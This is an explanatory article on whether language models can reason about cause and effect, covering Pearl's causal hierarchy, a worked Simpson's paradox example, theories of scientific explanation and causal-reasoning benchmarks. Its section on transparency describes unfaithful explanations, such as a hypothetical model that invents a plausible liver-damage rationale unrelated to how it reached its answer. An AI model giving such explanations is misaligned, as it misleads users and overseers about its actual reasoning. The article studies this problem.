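# Causal reasoning in language models and the transparency of their scientific explanations

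## What separates a causal explanation from an accurate prediction?

Causal reasoning is reasoning about what produces what, such as whether a drug cures a disease or whether a tax cut raised sales. It requires more than noticing that two things occur together, since they can do so when neither affects the other. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mostly by predicting text. People now ask them to interpret data, propose hypotheses and explain scientific results. This raises the questions of whether a model that learned by prediction can tell a cause from a correlation, and whether its explanations show how it got its answers. The vocabulary for both questions comes partly from statistics and partly from the philosophy of science.

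### How a language model comes to write an explanation

A language model is, formally, a probability distribution over strings of text. Its developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a neural network to estimate the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole passage. During training, the developers run the network on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, the program draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. A sentence becomes probable because it resembles what people have written, and no step in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true.

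Most current models also generate a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the steps can affect the answer. Developers strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes as rewarding chains of thought that end in correct answers. Because the reward depends on the answer, a trace with muddled or irrelevant steps receives the same reward as a clear one if both end correctly.

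Users often do not see the model's reasoning trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the companies' interfaces supplied only summaries of the reasoning.

### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

Most of this research uses a formal language from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, centered on the structural causal model (SCM). An SCM is usually defined as a set of variables, a set of outside influences that act as noise, and an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and its noise (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Its causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

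Take a hospital where doctors give a drug more readily to patients who are badly ill. Let S stand for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery, with U₁, U₂ and U₃ as noise. The SCM is

S = f(U₁)
T = g(S, U₂)
R = h(S, T, U₃)

and its graph has arrows from S to T, from S to R and from T to R. Severity is a confounder here, a common cause of treatment and recovery. It would make the two correlate even if the drug were sugar.

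An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. Pearl writes "give everyone the drug" as do(T=1). In the SCM, this replaces the equation for T with T = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, it removes the arrow from severity to treatment. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, contrast intervention with conditioning, which leaves the system unchanged and only restricts attention to cases where a variable happened to take some value. So P(R=1 | T=1) is the recovery rate among people who got the drug, while P(R=1 | do(T=1)) is the recovery rate if everyone got it.

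Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels:

- Association, written P(y | x), concerns what one observation indicates about another. His example is "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?"
- Intervention, written P(y | do(x), z), concerns what happens if someone acts: will my headache go away if I take aspirin?
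- Counterfactuals, written P(yₓ | x′, y′), concern what would have happened in a case that has already turned out some other way. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"

A model that can answer questions at one level of Pearl's causal hierarchy can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher ones. Pearl holds that no amount of passive observation can settle a question about intervention, and that a learning system that only fits its data stays at the level of association, whatever objective it optimises. Text is an unusual kind of data because it includes reports of experimental results, but how much that helps a language model is a separate question.

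### A treatment that helps and looks harmful

Suppose the hospital has 100 mild and 100 severe patients, and that within each group the choice of who gets the drug is as good as random.

| Severity | Treated | Treated who recover | Untreated | Untreated who recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

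The drug adds ten percentage points for both mild and severe patients, yet treated patients overall do fourteen points worse than untreated patients. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises because four in five treated patients were severely ill to begin with.

We can find the drug's effect from P(R=1 | do(T=t)), which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive from ordinary data in four steps. Pₘ denotes probabilities in the altered model, where severity no longer influences treatment.

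1. By the definition of an intervention, P(R=1 | do(T=t)) = Pₘ(R=1 | T=t).
2. Splitting the patients by severity turns the right-hand side into Σₛ Pₘ(R=1 | T=t, S=s) Pₘ(S=s | T=t).
3. In the altered model treatment carries no information about severity, so Pₘ(S=s | T=t) is simply Pₘ(S=s).
4. The intervention does not change how many patients are severely ill, or how a patient of given severity responds to the drug. Both remaining terms therefore equal their values in the original data.

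The result is the adjustment formula:

P(R=1 | do(T=t)) = Σₛ P(R=1 | T=t, S=s) P(S=s)

Half of the 200 patients have mild cases and half have severe ones. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, and treating no one gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60, so the drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points.

The misleading figures are averages of the same four recovery rates, weighted differently. Among treated patients, 20% are mild cases and 80% are severe, so the overall recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. Among untreated patients, 80% are mild and 20% are severe, so the rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72. A randomised trial gives both groups the same mix, so it needs no adjustment for severity.

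Suppose a program forecasts recovery using only whether a patient was treated. It predicts a 58% recovery rate for treated patients and 72% for untreated patients, and it is right on average as long as doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way. If a hospital concluded from the forecast that the drug lowers recovery and withdrew it, overall recovery would fall from the current 65% to 60%. The program lacks what Binkyte and colleagues call interventional accuracy, which is accuracy measured after someone has changed the system that generates the data.

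Adding severity as an input makes the program's forecasts match the effects of treatment within each group. But the same remedy can produce the wrong answer, as a case from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell shows. The numbers in the table stay the same, but "mild" becomes "normal blood pressure at the end of the study" and "severe" becomes "high blood pressure at the end of the study". Doctors now assign the drug at random, and the drug itself raises blood pressure. No arrow enters T, so there is nothing to adjust for, and the bottom row gives the drug's true effect, which is harmful.

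In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) points out that the two graphs are observationally equivalent. Either one can generate any data the other can, so neither a bigger sample nor a better forecaster would tell them apart. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the table about which variable affects which. Given a graph, Pearl's back-door criterion identifies which variables to adjust for. They must not be effects of the treatment, and they must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. If the hospital never recorded severity, and nothing it did record blocks the path, the criterion gives no way to recover the effect.

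Even a perfect trial leaves counterfactual questions open, such as whether a patient who took a drug and got better would have recovered without it. Suppose a trial confirms that 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. One possibility is that, of every 100 such patients, 40 recover either way, 10 recover only with the drug and 50 never recover. A severe patient who took the drug and got better would then have had a 40 in 50, or 80%, chance of recovering without it. Another possibility is that 50 recover only with the drug, 40 recover only without it and 10 never recover, which makes that chance zero. Both possibilities produce the same trial results. Because no patient can both take the drug and go without it, distinguishing them requires the equation for recovery, including how the noise enters it.

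Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between the general claim that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and the claim that smoking caused a specific patient's cancer. They also use "intervention" more loosely than Pearl does, to mean an action that someone introduces into a situation described in words. Scores on questions about such interventions therefore don't directly measure skill with the do-operator.

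### Explanation as derivation, explanation as what-if

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation treated it as nearly the same thing as prediction. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. Their opening example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops at first because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does. It then rises because mercury expands much more than glass once the heat reaches it.

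Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include laws that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. On this view, explanation and prediction differ only in timing, since the same deduction explains an event that has already happened and predicts one that hasn't. The forecasting program in the hospital would still fail to explain anything, because "treated patients recover less often" is hardly a law. But a forecaster whose output did follow from true laws would meet their standard.

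An argument can correctly derive a fact from general laws without explaining it, as two well-known counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* show. In the first, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same laws, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. In the second, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are irrelevant to why Jones does not become pregnant.

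A defender can answer that deduction from laws is still necessary and only needs a supplement. This is reasonable, but it concedes that the supplement, which looks a lot like causation, distinguishes explanations from other deductions in both examples. Salmon first tried to supply it with statistics, counting a factor as explanatory if it changes the probability of the outcome. This approach has the same difficulty as the hospital's, because a chain in which A causes B and B causes C implies the same pattern of statistical dependence as a structure in which B causes both A and C.

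On James Woodward's interventionist account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the form an explanation takes on this account. It contains a true causal generalisation, E = f(C), and the actual value of C, which together must show how E would have differed had C been different. Woodward calls the questions it answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long straight charged wire because it also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, since repainting the wire would not change the field. Likewise, in Salmon's case, the pills do not explain why John Jones is not pregnant, since he would not become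 pregnant without them. The flagpole's shadow does not explain the pole's height, since the shadow lengthens towards evening while the height stays the same.

Woodward adds that causal generalisations differ in their invariance, the range of interventions under which they hold. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds until someone stretches the spring too far. In the hospital, the recovery rates of 90%, 80%, 50% and 40% stay the same when prescribing policy changes, so they can be part of an explanation of recovery. The overall rates of 58% and 72% cannot, because they change with the policy.

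Philosophers who take mechanisms as the model of explanation think Woodward's account asks too little. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works, and they regard a bare link from input to output as at best a sketch of an explanation. Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs, and some argue that leaving detail out can improve one. Interventionists do not claim to cover every scientific explanation, since some may not be causal. Woodward's account still has a practical advantage over Hempel's for judging what a language model writes, because it supplies a test that does not depend on how the explanation sounds. An evaluator can pick a factor that the explanation names, ask what would happen if it changed, and compare the answer with an experiment.

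### Three things "transparent" can mean

People who call a model's explanation transparent may mean that it is correct, faithful or legible. A correct explanation names the real causes in the world. A faithful one matches what produced the model's answer. A legible one is easy for a person to follow. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two, and the hospital example illustrates each case. Suppose someone gives a language model the table and asks whether the drug works.

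In the correct-only case, the model answers yes because the question mentioned "our excellent new drug", then prints the adjustment calculation as forty lines of unlabelled symbols. The calculation is right about the drug, but it played no part in the answer, and hardly anyone could follow it.

An explanation can be faithful without being readable or causally correct. Suppose the model answers no because 58 is less than 72, and an engineer exports every arithmetic operation the network performed. The record matches the computation exactly, but it is far too long for anyone to read. The answer it records is also based on a confounded difference, which doesn't measure the drug's effect.

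*Legible only.* The model again answers no because 58 is less than 72, but it writes that the drug slows recovery by straining the liver. This explanation is easy to understand, but the drug doesn't affect the liver, and the model didn't base its answer on the liver.

Researchers separated some of these properties well before chatbots became common. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe systems in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations written by humans, produces the accompanying text. Such a text can be very convincing even though nothing in the design ties it to the decision. They worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend. *Benchmarking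 Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that explicitly separates faithfulness from correctness: faithfulness is accuracy about the model's decision-making process, whether or not the explanation gives a good argument for the right answer. A model's explanation can therefore be a textbook argument for a true conclusion and still be unfaithful, if the model reached that conclusion in a different way.

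Plausibility and legibility are related but distinct, since a reader can follow an explanation without believing it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, partly combines them by treating plausibility as whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable, and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals. Definitions of legibility also vary. Roytburg and colleagues found that some earlier work defined it by whether a human can read and follow a trace, and other work by how well a weaker model can catch bad answers. They instead give a weaker model part of a trace and measure how often it can then finish the problem. Among the twelve open models they tested, gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked eleventh on this measure, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first with 70% accuracy. Across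 all twelve, the relation between accuracy and helpfulness to a weaker model was weakly negative. Because the readers were small language models, the result is only indirect evidence about human readers.

Correctness and faithfulness both involve causal claims, but about different systems. "The drug raises recovery" is a claim about what would happen if doctors changed the treatment, whereas "the model answered no because of the totals" is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the totals in the prompt. Woodward's what-if test applies to both. It also exposes explanations that have no connection to what the model computed. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the output of some methods stays the same after researchers scramble the model's learned weights.

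Close reading cannot replace this kind of test. Du and colleagues, who mostly used Alibaba's small Qwen3 models, measured how much each step in a chain of thought mattered by restarting the model many times from just before and just after the step and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one trace, on a competition geometry problem, two steps read almost alike. Both raise the possibility of an error, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of a point. The first step did not change the probability of the final answer, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

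## Can a model learn cause and effect from text?

### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose a very large data set records two quantities, X and Y. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. At least two SCMs produce exactly these data. In both, the noise terms U₁ and U₂ are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.36.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
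|---|---|---|
| Equations | X = U₁, Y = 0.8X + U₂ | Y = U₁, X = 0.8Y + U₂ |
| Average Y among cases where X happens to be 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average Y after someone sets X to 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Means, variances and the correlation determine a joint normal distribution, so the two SCMs give the same value for every probability that anyone could estimate from the data. They give different results for do(X=1), which replaces the equation for X. If X causes Y, Y responds. If Y causes X, the average of Y stays at 0 because the equation for Y doesn't contain X.

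A program trained to predict pairs of correlated values x and y cannot determine which structural causal model (SCM) produced them. It can learn P(x) and then P(y | x), or P(y) and then P(x | y), and both products equal P(x, y). The correlation could arise because x causes y, because y causes x, or because a hidden common cause affects both. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) note in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* that observation alone cannot distinguish these three structures.

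The normal distribution matters here because, if the noise had another shape, one could usually infer the direction of causation from the data, assuming linear effects and no hidden common cause. Those assumptions would have to come from outside the data.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this point in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They say that one level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one for a given SCM if every SCM over the same observed variables that matches the given SCM at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, observational data would be enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every SCM, no level collapses to a lower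 one. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one.

The result is stronger for association and intervention, where it has no exceptions. If the variables in an SCM depend on one another, one can always build another SCM that fits the same data, in which a single hidden variable drives them all and none affects any other. If they are independent, one can add an effect that does not change the data.

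Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment and two hidden coin flips. Patients receive the treatment when the coins match. Untreated patients recover if the first coin is heads, and treated patients recover if either coin is heads. Half of the treated patients recover, because matching coins are both heads half the time. Half of the untreated patients recover too. Treatment and recovery are therefore uncorrelated, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

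The theorem therefore implies that no method can reliably answer questions about interventions on a set of variables from their observational probabilities alone, without added assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that this does not rule out causal inference in general. Observational data combined with a causal graph are often enough, as in the hospital example, which used the adjustment formula.

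*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that machine learning cannot overcome confounding through scale alone. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, and a million more student records would not show whether struggling students should work less. Answering that question requires an expert's knowledge of which causal models are plausible, or data from interventions or from natural events that resemble them. Whether the theorem limits a language model therefore depends on whether text counts as observational data.

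### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept the theorem but point out a "loop hole" in it, which is that the causal assumptions needed for inference can themselves appear in the data as sentences. A scientist might infer that altitude lowers temperature by running a causal discovery algorithm on thousands of paired measurements, while a language model can learn the same conclusion from Wikipedia as an association between words.

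"Causal Parrots" defines a "meta SCM" as a structural causal model (SCM) whose observational probabilities answer interventional questions about another SCM. Its example starts from a real correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel laureates per head. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has high chocolate consumption if one coin lands heads and many laureates if a second coin does, while poor countries have neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of those with high chocolate consumption do. Forcing chocolate consumption to be high in every country would leave the share with many laureates at a quarter.

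We can add a variable whose value is the causal graph itself, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. Anyone who observes that variable can give the right answer, a quarter, without running an experiment. On this view, a sentence such as "chocolate doesn't win Nobel prizes, rich countries just have more of both" is an observation of the graph.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly exactly when the correct answer minimises its training error, meaning that the fact was in the training text and was the best continuation of the question. On this view, the model recites causal knowledge that people worked out, so they call it a "causal parrot". Because text also contains false causal claims, the conjecture would explain why models are right on some causal questions and wrong on others.

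The conjecture is hard to test. The researchers who proposed it say a proof would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text, showing that the true causal facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and their experiments with GPT-3, Luminous, OPT and GPT-4 address only the third. The results were uneven, which is consistent with both recitation and poor causal reasoning.

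One of their own tests seems to conflict with the idea that models only recall stored facts. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, invented things that no encyclopedia describes. But the questions supplied the causal links, and a model could learn the rule "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" from text. GPT-4 could therefore apply a general rule to new names, which takes more than repeating a fact but much less than discovering one.

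The argument also has an internal tension. Zečević and colleagues define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, and add that the source of the answer doesn't matter. By that definition, a model that recites correct answers is causal for those questions. Their stronger claim, that such a model doesn't understand, depends on a distinction between learning from measurements and reading the result. But most people who know that smoking causes cancer have only read it, or heard it from someone who had. A good reader probably differs from a parrot in being able to apply the fact to a case the text did not cover.

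### Learning to experiment without acting

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that text can contain interventional as well as observational data, even though a model that only reads it is a passive learner. For example, the experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper.

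The two SCMs for X and Y show why this matters. A file of paired values looks the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X. But if somebody sets X to 1 and publishes the outcome, the published average of Y will be near 0.8 if X causes Y and near 0 if Y causes X. A model that predicts the published text well has to predict different sentences in the two cases. The causal hierarchy theorem remains true, but it no longer rules out learning the answer to this question from text. It still rules that out where nobody has run the experiment, or where the only reports describe correlations in causal language.

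Lampinen and colleagues then asked whether a passive learner could pick up a strategy for discovering new facts. They simulated a system of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph, effect strengths and noise in every episode. In the first phase of each episode, an agent had five steps, enough to intervene once on each variable and observe the results. In the second, it was given the name of one variable and had to maximize that variable's value.

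The learner, a small transformer network, learned to imitate recordings of an expert program and never acted during training. The expert tried every variable, worked out the graph and then chose the best intervention. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the trained network act for itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to maximise E.

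The network achieved close to the best possible reward. Simple shortcuts might have earned much of that reward, so the researchers compared the network's choices with those of four shortcuts. Two used the experimental results crudely, for example by repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. The other two used only correlations. The network's choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any shortcut. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, the network also learned to experiment on just the relevant five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

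A further test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained purely to predict text. In the task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. The model was not told which property it was, but could find out by changing objects and checking the result. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the deciding property was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then solve cases where the third property decided the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

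These experiments show that a model can learn, by imitation, a procedure for finding causes that works on causes it did not see in training. They don't show that a model can identify the causes in any real system before it experiments. The network also had to intervene at test time, because observation alone was not enough. Learning was also easier here than it would be from published science, which is much messier. The graphs were tiny, the expert's demonstrations were near-optimal, and the researchers chose Chinchilla's worked examples based on how well they performed on the two familiar properties.

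### Varied text as a substitute for experiments

Another reply is that models learn about cause and effect during ordinary training. Pietsch (2026), a philosopher of science, argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that Pearl's framework does little to explain how language models learn causal structure, because the models never use the do-operator. He thinks an older idea, John Stuart Mill's method of difference, explains it better. The method is to compare two situations that are alike in every relevant respect but one. If the outcomes differ, that respect made the difference. People use this method when they flip the light switches in an unfamiliar room one at a time.

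Pietsch treats the preceding words as the circumstances and the next word as the outcome. In his example, the training text contains four sentences that each end in a translation. The first gives "Hund" as the German for the English word "dog". The second differs only in calling "dog" a token instead of a word. The third has French instead of German and ends in "chien", while the fourth has "cat" instead of "dog" and ends in "Katze".

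A model will predict at least one last word wrongly if it ignores the change from "German" to "French" or from "dog" to "cat", or if it treats the change from "word" to "token" as important. Training penalises these errors, so with enough variety in the text, the model gradually learns which changes matter.

He extends the argument to misleading correlations. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and people wear raincoats in 95% of the cases where the street is wet. A model that relies on raincoats will sometimes be wrong about the street, while one that relies on rain never will, so training should teach a model to ignore the raincoats.

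A predictor can discard some false clues this way, but the example depends on the text mentioning the rain. If a passage mentions only raincoats, they become the best available clue, and training rewards the model for using them. Another problem is that a model may have to predict a cause from its effect. A wet street helps it guess the weather, but hosing down a street doesn't bring rain.

Pietsch's own mathematics supports the same conclusion. Suppose a word follows a certain context in a fraction y of the training cases, and the model gives it probability x. The average training loss is −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x), which is lowest when x = y. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, which are associations between words.

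Mill's method avoids this problem only if nothing else relevant differs between the situations, which Pietsch calls homogeneity. For language models, he takes this to mean that the preceding words are enough to determine the probabilities of the next one. That is reasonable for predicting words, but it doesn't rule out confounders in the world the words describe. Pietsch allows for this gap when he says that structure in the text represents structure in the world if the training texts are "adequately chosen", which is an important condition.

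### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it copes well with changes to its environment. The agent sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible.

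Their theorem rests on several conditions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the score. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but a robot moving boxes does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent does well after every "local" intervention on the environment's variables, and after random mixtures of these. A local intervention sets a variable to a constant, or shifts or flips its value, without consulting the other variables.
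- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its job easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need if it had to work out the change for itself.

Under these conditions, for almost all decision tasks, the agent's optimal decisions determine the whole causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that influence the score. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. Weak causal links may then be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such interventions.

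The proof uses the points where an agent's decision changes, as the treatment with the two hidden coins illustrates. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a patient recovers. Someone treats the patient with probability q and otherwise prevents recovery. Since treatment gives a recovery rate of 3/4, the chance of recovery is 0.75q, and the best guess switches from "no" to "yes" when q passes 2/3. An observer who sees only where the switch happens can calculate 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75, the effect that no amount of passive data would have revealed. With enough switching points, the observer can reconstruct the entire model.

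Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later relaxed the first condition in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment. But according to *General agents contain world models* (2025), even an optimal agent need not learn how its actions change the state of the world if it optimizes only for immediate results.

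The theorem's form fits a text predictor quite well. Richens and Everitt count prediction among the tasks it covers, with the predicted word as the decision and the negative training loss as the score. A prompt can describe the intervention, as in "suppose someone sets X to 1". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the same notion of an agent to question answering, where the decision is an answer and the score is someone's evaluation of it. It defines a "robustly capable" agent as one whose policy is optimal after any shift.

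Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a language model meets that definition. Training measures the loss on text from a fixed mixture of sources, whereas the theorem requires good performance after every local intervention on everything that influences the score, including interventions nobody has tried or described. So the theorem doesn't establish whether a text predictor has learned a causal model of the world. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge, but they have not proved it.

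They also point out that an incentive to learn a causal model does not help if the training data do not contain enough information to identify one. A learner that has seen only pairs of X and Y values cannot reliably adapt to interventions, however strongly its training rewards adapting. This agrees with the causal hierarchy theorem.

"Learned" also has a narrow meaning in the theorem. The agent's policy carries the same information as a causal model, in the sense that an observer could reconstruct the model by watching enough decisions. The network doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a graph or be able to put the model into words, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still give false explanations of its decisions.

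### What the theory leaves to experiment

These results are consistent with a language model knowing a great deal about causes, provided that its training text reports enough interventions or states enough causal facts. We can find out whether the text does so on a given subject, and how much of it a particular model has absorbed, only by testing that model.

A correct answer about smoking or altitude is weak evidence in such a test, because the model may have read it. An invented system is more informative. A tester could give a model only pairs of values for X and Y, with made-up names, and ask what happens if someone sets X to 1. A confident answer of 0.8 or 0 would be wrong, because the data don't settle the matter. The tester could then add the result of one experiment, or state which variable causes which, and see whether the model gives the right number. The tester could also change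 the system again, in a way the prompt describes but no text could have covered. This would measure how wide a range of interventions the model can handle, which is the quantity that matters in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

If no one has done the relevant experiment and background knowledge can't fill the gap, reading more text won't help, and the model or its users have to intervene. Cooper and Velasquez trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, to choose which variable in a simulated system to set next, and to what value. A separate program used the results to estimate the system's equations. With five variables and the same number of interventions, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method of choosing experiments. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the training procedure tries four candidate experiments on the simulated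 system before committing to one, and a laboratory would have to pay for all four. Cooper and Velasquez also supplied the causal graph, so the experiments were needed only to measure how the known causes act, not to find out which variables cause which.

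## How well do language models answer causal questions?

The best models tested in 2026 correctly answer more than 90% of questions that supply a causal graph and the relevant probabilities. Models have done less well at distinguishing direct causes from indirect ones and at recognising that a treatment has no effect, though most of those tests used older or smaller models. A model can also score highly with little causal inference if the answer was in its training data, the question's wording reveals it, or the problem reduces to arithmetic.

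### Recalling causes and inferring them

Early tests mostly covered causes that people had already written about. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT models could infer causal relations from variable names alone. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* that the models outperformed traditional statistical methods. Without measurements, the models had to rely on their training text, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a relation that nobody has described. Kıcıman's team also reported strong results on counterfactual questions, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such questions typically give a single premise and ask what would have happened without it.

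In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recall from inference by testing four models on news published after their training data ended. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024 into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with some background. For a harder set, it also generated false cause-and-effect pairs as wrong answers. The table compares the models' accuracy on these questions and on three earlier benchmarks.

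| Model | COPA (text from before 2011) | e-CARE (before 2020) | CausalNet (text by ChatGPT) | 2024 news, easy | 2024 news, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 30 points lower on the hard news questions than on COPA. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly retrieve causal knowledge from their training, which is broadly in line with the causal parrots argument. But the news questions differ from the older ones in design as well as age, which confounds the comparison. The easy and hard sets came from the same articles, yet Claude 3 Opus scored 6.6 points lower on the hard set. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet than on the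 older e-CARE, though possibly because ChatGPT's text resembles what models train on. A cleaner test would use questions made from old and new articles by the same procedure.

Prior knowledge can also override evidence in the prompt. In a single illustrative scenario, Du, Chen and colleagues simulated data on a drink's health effects, varying the brand name and whether the drink was beneficial or harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whichever effect the data contained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time.

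### Calculating from a stated graph

Each question in CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, includes all the information needed to answer it. A program picks a causal graph and a set of probabilities, calculates the correct answer and writes a yes-or-no question. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. One might describe the graph in words, give recovery rates of 40% for untreated patients and 60% for treated patients, and ask whether treatment would raise the chance of recovery.

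*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that the original accuracies were 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4. Guessing would get about 50%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and tested later models. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, such as their length, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". The table gives overall accuracy and accuracy on two of the ten question types.

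| Model | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81.4% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

The random forest does well because the program's questions contain patterns. Many questions about a treatment's effect can be answered by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Comparing the hospital's overall recovery rates of 58% and 72% this way would give the wrong answer. The answers to the collider-bias questions depend only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect".

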